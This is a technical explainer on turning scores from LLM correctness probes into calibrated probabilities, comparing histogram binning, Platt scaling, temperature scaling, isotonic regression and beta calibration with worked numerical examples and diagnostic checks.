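# Turning LLM probe scores into calibrated probabilities: histogram binning, Platt scaling and temperature scaling

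## From a probe's score to a probability of being correct

A large language model (LLM) writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones. To tell them apart, researchers train probes, which are small models that take the LLM's internal activations as input and score how likely each answer is to be correct. The raw score seldom works as a probability, so a further step, calibration, maps scores to observed rates of correctness. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, chose histogram binning because temperature scaling and Platt scaling left all their scores "concentrated within a small range such as [0.2, 0.6]". Both rejected methods are standard and fit a smooth curve to the data by a sensible criterion, so it is not obvious why they would confine the scores to a narrow range, or whether binning fixes the problem.

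### Activations, labels and probes

An LLM handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called hidden activations, which the next layer takes as input. LLaMA2-7B, one of the LLMs in the 2024 study, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per token in each. A probe uses only a small part of these activations. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) used those from the final layer at the last token of the answer. In an LLM of this kind, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole question and answer. Liu and colleagues generally got better results from a middle layer.

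Training also needs labels, so researchers have the LLM answer questions with known solutions and automatically grade each answer 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Liu and colleagues accepted an answer to an open question if its Rouge-1 score, a measure of shared words, was at least 0.3 against the reference answer. For translations they used the same cut-off with BLEU, another overlap measure, and for multiple-choice questions they required the letter to match. Alves and Vermeersch were stricter with reading-comprehension questions, requiring the answer to contain a reference answer or reach a word-overlap score of 0.8. The final probability is therefore the probability of passing the grading rule, which is not quite the probability of being true. In Alves and Vermeersch's data, 81% of the validation answers passed when the grader could match any of several reference answers, and 74% when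 it had only one.

The simplest common probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation vector h by a weight, adds a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the interval from 0 to 1:

s = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower the log loss, a penalty that grows when a correct answer gets a low score or an incorrect answer gets a high one. The LLM does not change. The probe of Alves and Vermeersch has 2,304 weights and one constant. Liu and colleagues instead used a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees.

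### Why the output need not be a probability

The function σ guarantees only that its output lies between 0 and 1. In principle, log loss pulls that output towards the true chance of correctness. Liu and colleagues note that the function with the lowest expected loss is exactly that chance if data are unlimited and the model can take any shape. Probes have limited data and a restricted shape, and many of them do not minimise plain log loss.

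Alves and Vermeersch weighted theirs. About three quarters of their training answers were correct, and to keep that majority from dominating they multiplied the loss on correct answers by w, the ratio of incorrect to correct answers, here about 1/3. The effect on the output is easy to work out. For a group of answers whose true chance of being correct is q, the weighted loss is lowest where

s / (1 − s) = w · q / (1 − q)

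The weight divides the odds that an answer is correct by three. An answer with a 0.9 chance of being correct has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, so its ideal score is 0.75. For an answer with a 0.75 chance, the ideal score is 0.5. The probe ranked answers well but was badly under-confident, with scores that differed from the observed accuracy by 22 percentage points on average. Part of that gap came from grading, because the training questions had one reference answer each and the validation questions often had several.

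Overfitting usually has the opposite effect, pushing scores towards 0 and 1. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained logistic probes on 800 medical statements, half of them wrong. Llama-3-8B, one of their four LLMs, supplies 4,096 activations per token. With more inputs than examples, a linear probe can usually separate its training data completely. Larger weights then always lower the training loss, which pushes the scores further towards 0 and 1. The probes were trained with a penalty on large weights, which limits this drift, but the average gap between score and accuracy was still 34 points. For one LLM, the best cut-off between correct and incorrect statements varied from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style of the text. Half the test statements were correct, so calibrated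 scores would have kept the best cut-off near 0.5. Overfitting plausibly explains part of this, though a change of writing style can shift scores by itself.

Other probes output scores that are not probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ridge regression, which fits a linear function to the labels 0 and 1 and can return values such as −0.1 or 1.2. A support vector machine returns a signed distance from a boundary, with no upper limit. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither, and yields a distribution over the three only after a calibration step. Rescaling such scores to run from 0 to 1 does not make them meaningful as frequencies. Calibration also depends on the probe's architecture. *What LLM Forecasters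 Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares probes that combine activations across tokens in different ways, and finds two types that rank forecasts about equally well, although one is persistently overconfident.

### Calibration and the calibration set

Write C = 1 for a correct answer and C = 0 for an incorrect one. Stated probabilities are calibrated if, for every value p that occurs,

P(C = 1 | stated probability = p) = p

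If a probe is calibrated, 70% of the answers it scores at 70% are correct. This condition is weaker than it looks, because it concerns groups of answers rather than individual ones. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) gives the example of a place where it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. A probe can do the same by giving every answer the base rate, which is the overall share of correct answers.

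The definition also doesn't specify whether the probability applies to a single response or to the question as a whole. An LLM usually samples its answers at random, so it may answer the same question correctly in six attempts out of ten. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the chance that a particular response is correct from the LLM's expected accuracy on the question, which in this example is 0.6 regardless of which response it gave. A probe that reads the finished answer normally predicts whether that particular response is correct.

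The mapping from score to probability should be fitted on labelled answers that weren't used to train the probe. An overfitted probe gives its own training answers scores near 1 when they are correct and near 0 when they are not, so a mapping fitted on them would turn extreme scores into probabilities near 1 or 0. The probe also gives extreme scores to new answers, but those scores are wrong much more often. The mapping must be tested on a third set of answers, because any fitted mapping looks better on the data it was fitted to. Mishra and colleagues split 200 held-out statements into 100 for calibration and 100 for testing. When labels are scarce, cross-fitting uses them more efficiently. Alves and Vermeersch divided their validation answers into ten parts and calibrated each part with a mapping fitted on the other nine.

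### Four mappings

Two of the usual mappings work on the log-odds of a score, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)). A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a score of 0.9 about 2.2, and a score of 0.1 about −2.2. Scores of 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so in practice people move them slightly towards 0.5.

**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by one positive number T, the temperature:

p = σ(logit(s) / T)

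A temperature above 1 moves all probabilities towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. A score of 0.5 stays the same regardless of the data. Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed the method in 2017 for image classifiers with many classes, and the formula here is the two-outcome version. Fitting finds the single value of T that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set.

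**Platt scaling** has two parameters, a slope a and an intercept b:

p = σ(a · logit(s) + b)

Platt scaling is the same as temperature scaling when b = 0 and a = 1/T. The intercept b lets the whole curve shift, which is necessary for a probe trained with class weights. John Platt devised the method in 1999 for support vector machines and applied the curve to the raw score. Alves and Vermeersch prefer to apply it to the log-odds because scores that are already calibrated then pass through unchanged, with a = 1 and b = 0. The fit again minimises log loss. Platt also softened the labels, replacing 1 by (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 0 by 1/(N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of correct and incorrect examples. This keeps the slope finite when the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

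*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a guide to correcting the confidence of a small decision model, reports a fit with a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of −0.45 for one group of items. With these values, the formula changes a raw score of 0.1 to 0.27 and a raw score of 0.9 to 0.52.

**Histogram binning**, which Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan introduced in 2001, fits no curve. It cuts the range of scores into M intervals and gives every answer in an interval the share of correct answers that the calibration set shows there:

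p = (correct calibration answers in the bin) / (all calibration answers in the bin)

The share of correct answers in a bin is also the constant with the smallest squared error within that bin. Equal-width bins all have the same length, so only the M shares are fitted. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of calibration answers, so the M − 1 inner boundaries are also fitted to the data. The difference matters most when scores are bunched in a small part of their range, because some equal-width bins are then nearly or completely empty, and the share can't be computed for an empty bin. Liu and colleagues used 20 equal-width bins.

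**Isotonic regression** also produces a step function, but it fits the positions of the steps to the data. Among all functions f that never decrease, it selects the one with the smallest sum of squared errors (C − f(s))² over the calibration set. The usual algorithm, pooling adjacent violators, sorts the answers by score and starts with each answer's label as its probability. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the algorithm merges the two and replaces them with their average, repeating this until no value is higher than the next. The number of parameters isn't fixed, and the result can have as many levels as there are distinct scores, so the method can do worse on small samples. On their 100 calibration statements, Mishra and colleagues reduced the average gap from 0.341 to 0.135 with Platt scaling, but only to 0.234 with isotonic regression, and they suspect overfitting.

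### Ten answers by hand

Suppose a calibration set holds ten answers, five of them correct. The table lists them by raw score, with the probability that each step method assigns. Both kinds of binning use five bins. The equal-width boundaries are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and each equal-mass bin holds two answers.

| Raw score | Correct? | Equal-width bins | Equal-mass bins | Isotonic regression |
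|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | no | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.22 | no | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.27 | yes | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.34 | no | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.38 | no | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.45 | yes | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.52 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.58 | yes | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.66 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.91 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The equal-width bin from 0.2 to 0.4 holds four answers, one of them correct, so its estimated probability is 0.25. The next bin holds three answers, two of them correct, so its estimate is 0.67. Isotonic regression starts from the labels sorted by score, which are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Two incorrect answers follow the correct one at 0.27, so the three are merged and each gets a probability of 1/3. The answers at 0.45 and 0.52 are merged in the same way and get 1/2. The rest are already in order.

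Suppose a new answer has a raw score of 0.30. Equal-width binning gives it 0.25, equal-mass binning 0.50 and isotonic regression 0.33. Temperature scaling, fitted to the same ten answers, gives 0.22 with T ≈ 0.68. Platt scaling gives 0.28, with a slope of about 1.75 and an intercept of about 0.55. With so few answers, the choice of method changes the result by a factor of two. The top bins are worse, because a single correct answer is enough to produce a probability of 1. People who use binning in practice guard against this. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, for example, requires at least ten items per bin.

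### Measuring the result

A **reliability diagram** plots stated probability against observed accuracy. Each point or bar represents one bin of answers, with the bin's mean score on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. Calibrated probabilities lie on the diagonal. For the raw scores in the example, the five equal-width bins give the points (0.08, 0), (0.30, 0.25), (0.52, 0.67), (0.66, 1) and (0.91, 1). The last three lie above the diagonal, so those scores are too low. The plain diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, so some authors scale the markers or add a histogram of the scores, as the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes.

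The **expected calibration error** (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |accuracy in bin m − mean stated probability in bin m|

Here n is the number of answers and n_m the number in bin m. ECE does not measure whether the probabilities distinguish one answer from another. It also depends on the bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence inside the same bin cancel. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the binned figure can drastically underestimate the true error. Histogram binning has an ECE of exactly zero on the ten answers above because it sets each probability to the accuracy of its bin. Random scores would have given the same result, so the method can only be tested on answers that were not used to fit it.

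The **Brier score** is the mean of (p − C)², the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Poor calibration and poor separation of correct from incorrect answers both raise the score, so a single Brier score is not enough to tell which problem a probe has.

**Log loss** is the mean of −ln p over correct answers and −ln(1 − p) over incorrect ones. It combines the same two faults in one number and has no upper limit. A single incorrect answer with a stated probability of 1 makes the average infinite, which is a problem for histogram binning when some bins hold few answers.

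**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. Temperature scaling leaves it unchanged, and so does Platt scaling with a positive slope.

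The ten raw scores can be compared with a predictor that gives every answer the base rate of 50%:

| | ECE (five equal-width bins) | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| 50% for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The constant prediction wins if we compare only ECE. The Brier score can also mislead when the raw scores are far from calibrated. Alves and Vermeersch's probe had an AUROC of 0.88, but its Brier score before calibration was 0.16, no better than predicting the base rate for every answer. Platt scaling cut its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score to 0.09 without changing its AUROC.

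## Theory: why a fitted curve can squeeze scores together

Platt scaling corrected Alves and Vermeersch's probe almost perfectly, but Liu and colleagues abandoned it because it squeezed their scores into a narrow range. Such compression has four possible causes. The scores may contain little information about correctness, the fitted curve may lack an intercept, the software may penalise steep slopes, or the true relation between score and correctness may have a shape that the curve cannot fit. Histogram binning can undo the compression unless the scores contain little information, although adding an intercept or removing a penalty is simpler where that is the only fault.

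The examples below apply Platt scaling to the raw score s, so that p = σ(a·s + b), unless they mention log-odds. They also assume that the stated shares of correct answers are exact, with no sampling noise.

### Weak signal

Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁, and those of incorrect answers a normal distribution with mean μ₀. Both have the same standard deviation τ, and the base rate is π. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score s is correct equal the base odds multiplied by the ratio of the two densities at s. In logarithms:

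ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(π / (1 − π)) + [(s − μ₀)² − (s − μ₁)²] / (2τ²)

The s² terms cancel, which leaves a straight line in s with

a = (μ₁ − μ₀) / τ² and b = ln(π / (1 − π)) − (μ₁² − μ₀²) / (2τ²)

This is Platt's curve. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, derive the same slope for equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, in which case the curve crosses 0.5 halfway between the two means. They add that the curve is exact even for scores that aren't normal, as long as the ratio of the two densities has the same form as it would for two normal distributions with equal variance.

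If the variances are unequal, the s² terms no longer cancel, and *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) shows that the log-odds become a quadratic function of the score. If the scores of incorrect answers vary more than those of correct ones, both very low and very high scores suggest an incorrect answer. Histogram binning can represent this pattern, but Platt scaling and isotonic regression can't, because their fitted probabilities never fall as the score rises.

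With equal variances, we can also work out how widely the calibrated probabilities should spread. Write d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / τ for the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Among correct answers, the calibrated log-odds are normal with mean ln(π / (1 − π)) + d²/2 and standard deviation d. Among incorrect answers the mean is ln(π / (1 − π)) − d²/2, and the standard deviation is again d. The AUROC also depends only on d:

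AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The AUROC and the base rate therefore fix the whole distribution of calibrated probabilities. For a base rate of 40%, it looks like this:

| AUROC | d | Range of the middle 80% of calibrated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.19 to 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.09 to 0.78 |
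| 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.02 to 0.92 |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would therefore produce nearly the range that Liu and colleagues disliked, even if it were perfectly calibrated. Stretching its probabilities would make them overconfident.

The spread of the raw scores doesn't affect the calibrated probabilities here, because the slope adjusts to it. At an AUROC of 0.70, the correct slope is 14.8 for tightly bunched scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 3.7 for scores with a standard deviation of 0.2. The calibrated probabilities are the same in both cases. Bunched scores cause compression only when something prevents the fit from reaching the correct, steep slope.

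Binning should not widen the range either. The share of correct answers in a bin estimates the average calibrated probability of the answers in it, and an average can't lie outside the range of the values being averaged. With plenty of data, binning gives the same range or a slightly narrower one. If it turns weak scores into widely spread probabilities, the likely reason is sampling noise in the bins.

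How well the equal-variance model fits real probes has to be tested on data. A linear probe's log-odds are a weighted sum of thousands of activations, and such sums are often roughly normal. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) gives conditions under which Platt scaling of a high-dimensional linear classifier becomes calibrated and optimal as the held-out set grows, but an LLM's activations may not meet those conditions.

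A probe can also lose signal through overfitting. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, study models that fit their training data perfectly although the classes overlap. Where two classes overlap completely, the right prediction is 1/2 for each, but such a model is confident in whichever label the nearest training example has. Temperature scaling can only flatten that prediction towards 1/k for each of the k classes. Chidambaram and Ge prove that this leaves a large error even if the temperature is chosen using the true probabilities. The error grows with the overlap and with the logarithm of k, and when there are many classes the scaled predictions are no better than guessing.

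With two outcomes, 1/k equals 1/2, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to probes. Their experiment is closer to the probe setting. They trained a neural network on 4,000 examples from two classes, each example a list of 300 normally distributed numbers, and varied the distance between the class means in each coordinate. After temperature scaling, the log loss was 0.26 for a distance of 0.25, 3.73 for 0.05 and 4.30 for 0.01. At a distance of 0.01, even a perfect classifier would have an AUROC of only 0.55, so nearly all the correct probabilities are close to 0.5, but the scaled outputs stayed near 0 and 1.

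These figures probably make temperature scaling look worse than it is. An infinite temperature gives every example a probability of 0.5 and a log loss of 0.69, so a log loss of 4.30 means the fitted temperature was far from the best one for the test data. A better fit would have pulled every output to about 0.5, which compresses the scores severely but is nearly correct for these data. At the same distance, Chidambaram and Ge obtained log losses between 0.74 and 0.82 with Mixup, a training method that blends examples and their labels. The version with the most blending gave outputs around 0.5.

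An overfitted probe may give the same extreme score to an answer it can classify reliably and to one it can't. Any mapping from score to probability, including histogram binning, will then give both answers the same probability. The remedy is to train the probe differently, for instance with more examples or a stronger penalty on its weights.

### A missing intercept

Log-odds are positive for scores above 0.5 and negative for scores below it. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive temperature, which doesn't change their sign, so it can never move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. This matters when the scores are bunched on one side of 0.5 and the true probabilities are not.

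Take 1,000 answers with only three different scores:

| Raw score | Answers | Share correct | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 400 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.62 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.66 | 200 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The scores are informative, with an AUROC of 0.76, but temperature scaling gives every answer the same probability. To see why, write β = 1/T and start from β = 0, where every output is 0.5. The log-likelihood, which is the total log loss with its sign reversed, changes with β at the rate

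Σ n · (share correct − 0.5) · logit(s) = −48.7 − 19.6 + 53.1 = −15.2

with one term per score and n the number of answers at that score. The rate is negative, so any β above 0 fits worse than β = 0. Because the log-likelihood is a concave function of β, it doesn't improve again further out. The best temperature is infinite. The 800 answers at 0.60 and 0.62 are mostly wrong and belong below 0.5, and the least harmful thing that a temperature can do for them is to move them to 0.5. This also destroys the ranking, which every finite temperature would have preserved.

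The outputs are not even calibrated on average, since 42% of the answers are correct. Platt scaling, which has an intercept, comes within two or three percentage points of the true fraction of correct answers at every score. Histogram binning also solves the problem if its boundaries separate the three scores, but adding an intercept requires fitting far fewer numbers.

Such data are easy to find. CVS Health's *Confidence Score Calibration Demo* computes confidence scores from the token probabilities of Google's LLM Gemini 2.5 Flash on short factual questions. The average score on 500 test questions was 0.90, but 48% of the answers were correct. Temperature scaling cannot lower a score from above 0.5 to below 0.5, even though about half of all the answers are wrong.

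Class weights cause a similar problem for probes. Alves and Vermeersch's weighting lowered all log-odds by ln 3. An intercept reverses that shift, but a temperature can't, because an answer whose ideal score dropped from 0.75 to 0.5 stays at 0.5 at every temperature.

The same floor appears when a program treats probabilities as log-odds. If s lies between 0 and 1 and the program computes σ(s/T) instead of σ(logit(s)/T), every output is at least 0.5, even for a score of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the outputs range from 0.50 to 0.73.

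This can happen in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning. The temperature routine in its *sklearn/calibration.py* treats a single column of numbers as log-odds. For classifiers that only supply probabilities, the library's calibration class avoids the error by first adding a second column with the probability of the other outcome. But if a classifier has a decision function, the class uses that instead and treats its values as log-odds. A ridge-regression probe wrapped so that its decision function returns values between 0 and 1 would therefore run into the floor. The routine also limits 1/T to between e⁻¹⁰ and e¹⁰, so an infinite temperature appears as a fitted value near 22,000. The accompanying notes recommend Platt scaling for badly calibrated classifiers on very imbalanced data because it has an intercept.

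### A penalty on the slope

Platt scaling is logistic regression with the score as its only input, as CVS Health describes it. Standard software often fits logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. This penalty is useful for a probe with thousands of weights, but in calibration it can flatten a curve that needs to be steep.

Suppose 500 answers have a score of 0.60 and 20% of them are correct, while another 500 have a score of 0.66 and 80% of them are correct. Unpenalised Platt scaling returns exactly 0.20 and 0.80. The log-odds have to rise from −1.39 to 1.39 over a distance of 0.06, so the slope is 46. With the common default penalty, the software minimises

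a² / 2 + total log loss

and gets a slope of 7.35, which gives probabilities of 0.445 and 0.555.

Giving every answer a probability of 0.5 produces a total log loss of 693. The correct slope lowers this by 193, to 500, but adds a penalty of 46.2² / 2, or about 1,070. A slope of 7.35 gives a log loss of 633 and a penalty of only 27, which is the lowest combined total for any slope. The penalty depends on the units of the score. If scores were on a scale from 0 to 100, the correct slope would be only 0.46, with a penalty of about 0.1.

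The number of calibration answers matters too, because the log loss is a sum over answers and the penalty isn't. The table shows the same two groups with different numbers of answers and different inputs.

| Calibration answers | Input to the penalised fit | Output at 0.60 | Output at 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | raw score | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | raw score | 0.445 | 0.555 |
| 10,000 | raw score | 0.30 | 0.70 |
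| 1,000 | log-odds | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | standardised score | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Standardising the scores before the fit, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, spreads out bunched scores and nearly removes the effect. With 100 answers, a typical number in small probe studies, the penalised fit on raw scores makes a score with an AUROC of 0.80 look useless.

Scores bunched close to 1 need even steeper slopes. In the CVS Health demonstration, isotonic regression mapped one test answer's score of 0.9967 to a probability of 0.54 and another's score of 0.99999 to 0.74. A logistic curve on the raw score would need a slope of about 275 to pass through both points. The penalty on that slope is about 37,800, more than 50 times the total log loss from assigning a probability of 0.5 to all 1,000 calibration answers. A curve fitted to the log-odds of the score needs a slope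 of only 0.15 for the same rise.

In scikit-learn, the outcome depends on which routine the user picks. *LogisticRegression* applies a squared penalty by default, with C set to 1.0. Larger values of C weaken the penalty, and setting C to infinity removes it. In *LogisticRegression*, a thread on the library's mailing list, Mueller (2019) quotes a user who wrote a logistic regression from scratch and matched scikit-learn's parameters exactly after adding the penalty with a weight of 1.

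The library's calibration class, CalibratedClassifierCV, has its own code for Platt scaling and doesn't penalise the slope. It only softens the labels as Platt proposed, which changes the two outputs in the example to 0.201 and 0.799. According to a comment in the code, multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change the result of an unpenalised fit.

Kull and colleagues write that the fit is ordinary logistic regression, available in any machine learning toolkit, such as scikit-learn. Someone who follows that advice with the default settings of LogisticRegression can penalise the slope without noticing. Binning would hide the mistake because it fits no slope, but removing the penalty or standardising the scores corrects it.

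### The wrong shape

Even an unpenalised curve with an intercept has only one slope. If the true log-odds rise steeply in one part of the range and stay flat in another, the fit has to compromise. The compromise can compress the probabilities of nearly all answers. Take 1,000 answers again:

| Raw score | Answers | Share correct | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 450 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
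| 0.95 | 450 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The log-odds rise from −0.85 at a score of 0.90 to 0.85 at 0.95, a slope of 34. A straight line with that slope reaches −31 at a score of 0, which gives the 30 correct answers there probabilities of almost zero and adds about 940 to the total log loss. The steep slope lowers the loss on the other 900 answers by only about 74. The fitted slope is therefore only 1.2, and the small group of scores at 0 prevents the curve from separating the large groups at 0.90 and 0.95. Fitting to the log-odds of the scores doesn't help, because even with the zeros replaced by 0.001, the outputs for the three scores are 0.23, 0.50 and 0.52.

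Isotonic regression recovers 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70, and so does histogram binning if a bin boundary separates 0.90 from 0.95. Ten equal-width bins would put both scores in the top bin and give all 900 answers a probability of 0.50, which is no better than Platt scaling.

ECE can be low despite this failure. Platt scaling maps the two large groups to 0.498 and 0.513. With 15 equal-width bins, both outputs fall into the bin from 0.467 to 0.533, where half of the answers are correct, and the ECE is about 0.01. With 10 bins, the same mapping has an ECE of 0.18 because a boundary at 0.5 separates the groups. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) describes the general problem. Averaging over bins lowers the measured error of a continuous mapping such as Platt scaling, so the binned estimate of the true error is unreliable.

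#### When the logistic shape fits

Kull and colleagues point out that Platt's curve, applied to scores between 0 and 1, cannot reproduce the identity function p = s, so it miscalibrates scores that were already calibrated. The size of the error depends on the data. If calibrated scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting logistic curve has a slope of about 5.2, and its outputs run only from 0.07 to 0.93. An answer with a correct score of 0.01 gets 0.07. The compression is mild, but it affects the extreme probabilities that someone might use to accept or reject answers automatically.

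Converting scores to log-odds removes this particular fault. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, prove a related result about undersampling, which means training on all examples of the rarer class and only a random share of the commoner one. If π₀ is the share of negative examples kept, a model that fits the reduced data perfectly produces scores γ that relate to the true probabilities p by

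ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln π₀ + ln(γ / (1 − γ))

Platt scaling represents this relation exactly when applied to the log-odds of γ, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of ln π₀, but it can't do so when applied to γ itself. Undersampling changes the odds in the same way as class weights, so the result also applies to a probe like that of Alves and Vermeersch.

The raw score is the better input when the true probability on the training data is a logistic function of the score, as with some models that push their scores towards 0.5. Phelps and colleagues prove that ordinary Platt scaling then remains exact after undersampling. For models that push scores towards 0 and 1, they find no simple transformation that meets the method's assumptions, and they recommend replacing the straight line with a smooth, flexible curve fitted to the log-odds.

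Part of the disagreement about Platt scaling comes from confusing these two versions. Phelps and colleagues report that Böken (2021), in *On the appropriateness of Platt scaling in classifier calibration*, showed that the method is justified in more situations than its critics had suggested. Böken argued that Platt designed it for scores that can take any real value, such as those from a support vector machine, so probabilities should first be converted to log-odds. Much of the criticism concerns the version without this conversion.

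The logistic shape is often reasonable for random forests, which Liu and colleagues used as their probe. A forest can give a score of 0 only if every tree does. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* shows an example where the scores cluster around 0.2 and 0.9, rarely come close to 0 or 1, and the observed shares follow an S-shaped curve. The guide recommends Platt scaling for under-confident models with similar errors at both ends. A badly wrong shape is therefore a less plausible explanation for the narrow range that Liu and colleagues saw, although this doesn't rule it out.

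#### Beta calibration

Kull and colleagues designed beta calibration for scores between 0 and 1. Where Platt's curve follows from two normal distributions with equal variance, theirs follows from two beta distributions, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1. Dividing one beta density by the other gives the mapping

p = σ(a · ln s − b · ln(1 − s) + c), with a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0

When a = b, the first two terms combine into a · logit(s), which makes the method the same as Platt scaling on log-odds. If c is also zero, it reduces to temperature scaling, as *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes. When a = b = 1 and c = 0, the scores don't change. The user can fit a, b and c with an ordinary logistic regression on two inputs, ln s and −ln(1 − s), but again has to switch off any default penalty.

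The extra parameter lets the curve treat low and high scores differently. Near 0, ln(1 − s) hardly changes, so a sets the slope, while near 1, ln s hardly changes, so b does. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) shows that if you plot the calibrated log-odds against the score's log-odds, the curve is roughly two straight lines that meet at a score of 0.5. This meeting point is fixed. In one of the paper's examples, the true relation is also mostly two straight segments, but they meet at a different score, and beta calibration doesn't fit them well.

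This limits its use for bunched scores. Between 0.90 and 0.99, ln s changes by only 0.1 while −ln(1 − s) changes by 2.3, so the curve effectively has a single slope there, as in Platt scaling. On the 1,000 answers with scores of 0, 0.90 and 0.95, beta calibration gives 0.14, 0.46 and 0.58. These estimates are better for the two large groups and worse for the small one. A perfect fit would need a large b for the steep rise between 0.90 and 0.95, and a negative a to keep the probability at 0.90 as low as it is near 0. Beta calibration does not allow a negative a because the probability could then fall as the score rises.

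The richer family does help on ordinary classifiers. Kull and colleagues calibrated seven types of classifier on 41 public datasets. One was AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers and tends to push scores towards 0 and 1. On its raw scores, Platt scaling gave a worse log loss than no calibration on 14 datasets, while beta calibration did so on only one. The two methods performed about equally well for support vector machines, whose scores tended towards the middle. A curve of the wrong shape is therefore a practical problem, but these results don't measure how often it occurs with LLM probes.

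#### Limits without assumptions about the data

Each of these curves fits some data but not all, and more calibration answers do not correct a wrong shape. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves more generally that parametric scaling methods can't offer an informative guarantee of calibration without assumptions about the data. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) describes the problem in terms of injective mappings, which never give two different scores the same probability. These include Platt scaling with a non-zero slope and temperature scaling with a finite temperature. For any such method, there are data on which its ECE is no better than a trivial bound.

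These results concern the worst case and do not imply that Platt scaling usually fails. It is hard to improve on when the scores are roughly normal with equal variance. But a good fit on one probe does not guarantee a good fit on the next, so the curve's shape needs checking for each probe.

### Telling the causes apart

A narrow range of outputs looks much the same whatever its cause, but a few quick checks distinguish the causes. They are easiest to do in the order below, because a missing intercept or a penalty would distort the later comparisons.

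The first thing to check is the average output on the calibration set, which must equal the base rate in an unpenalised fit with an intercept. This is because the log loss is lowest with respect to b only where the sum of p − C over all answers is zero. Platt's softened labels disturb the equality slightly. A clear gap, such as an average of 0.50 against a base rate of 0.42, suggests a missing intercept. So do a fitted temperature at the limit of its search range and a set of outputs that all lie on one side of 0.5. Printing the inputs to a temperature fit is also useful, because supposed log-odds that all lie between 0 and 1 are probably probabilities.

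You can detect a penalty by multiplying all scores by 100 and fitting again. An unpenalised fit gives the same probabilities, apart from rounding. In the example with scores of 0.60 and 0.66, the penalised outputs would change from 0.445 and 0.555 to 0.20 and 0.80.

The width of the outputs can then be compared with the width that the AUROC implies. In the example with scores of 0, 0.90 and 0.95, the AUROC is 0.70 and the base rate is 48%. Under the equal-variance model, the middle 80% of the probabilities should run from about 0.25 to 0.72, but Platt scaling puts 90% of the answers between 0.49 and 0.52, a much narrower range than the ranking justifies. The comparison is only a rough guide because real scores are rarely quite normally distributed.

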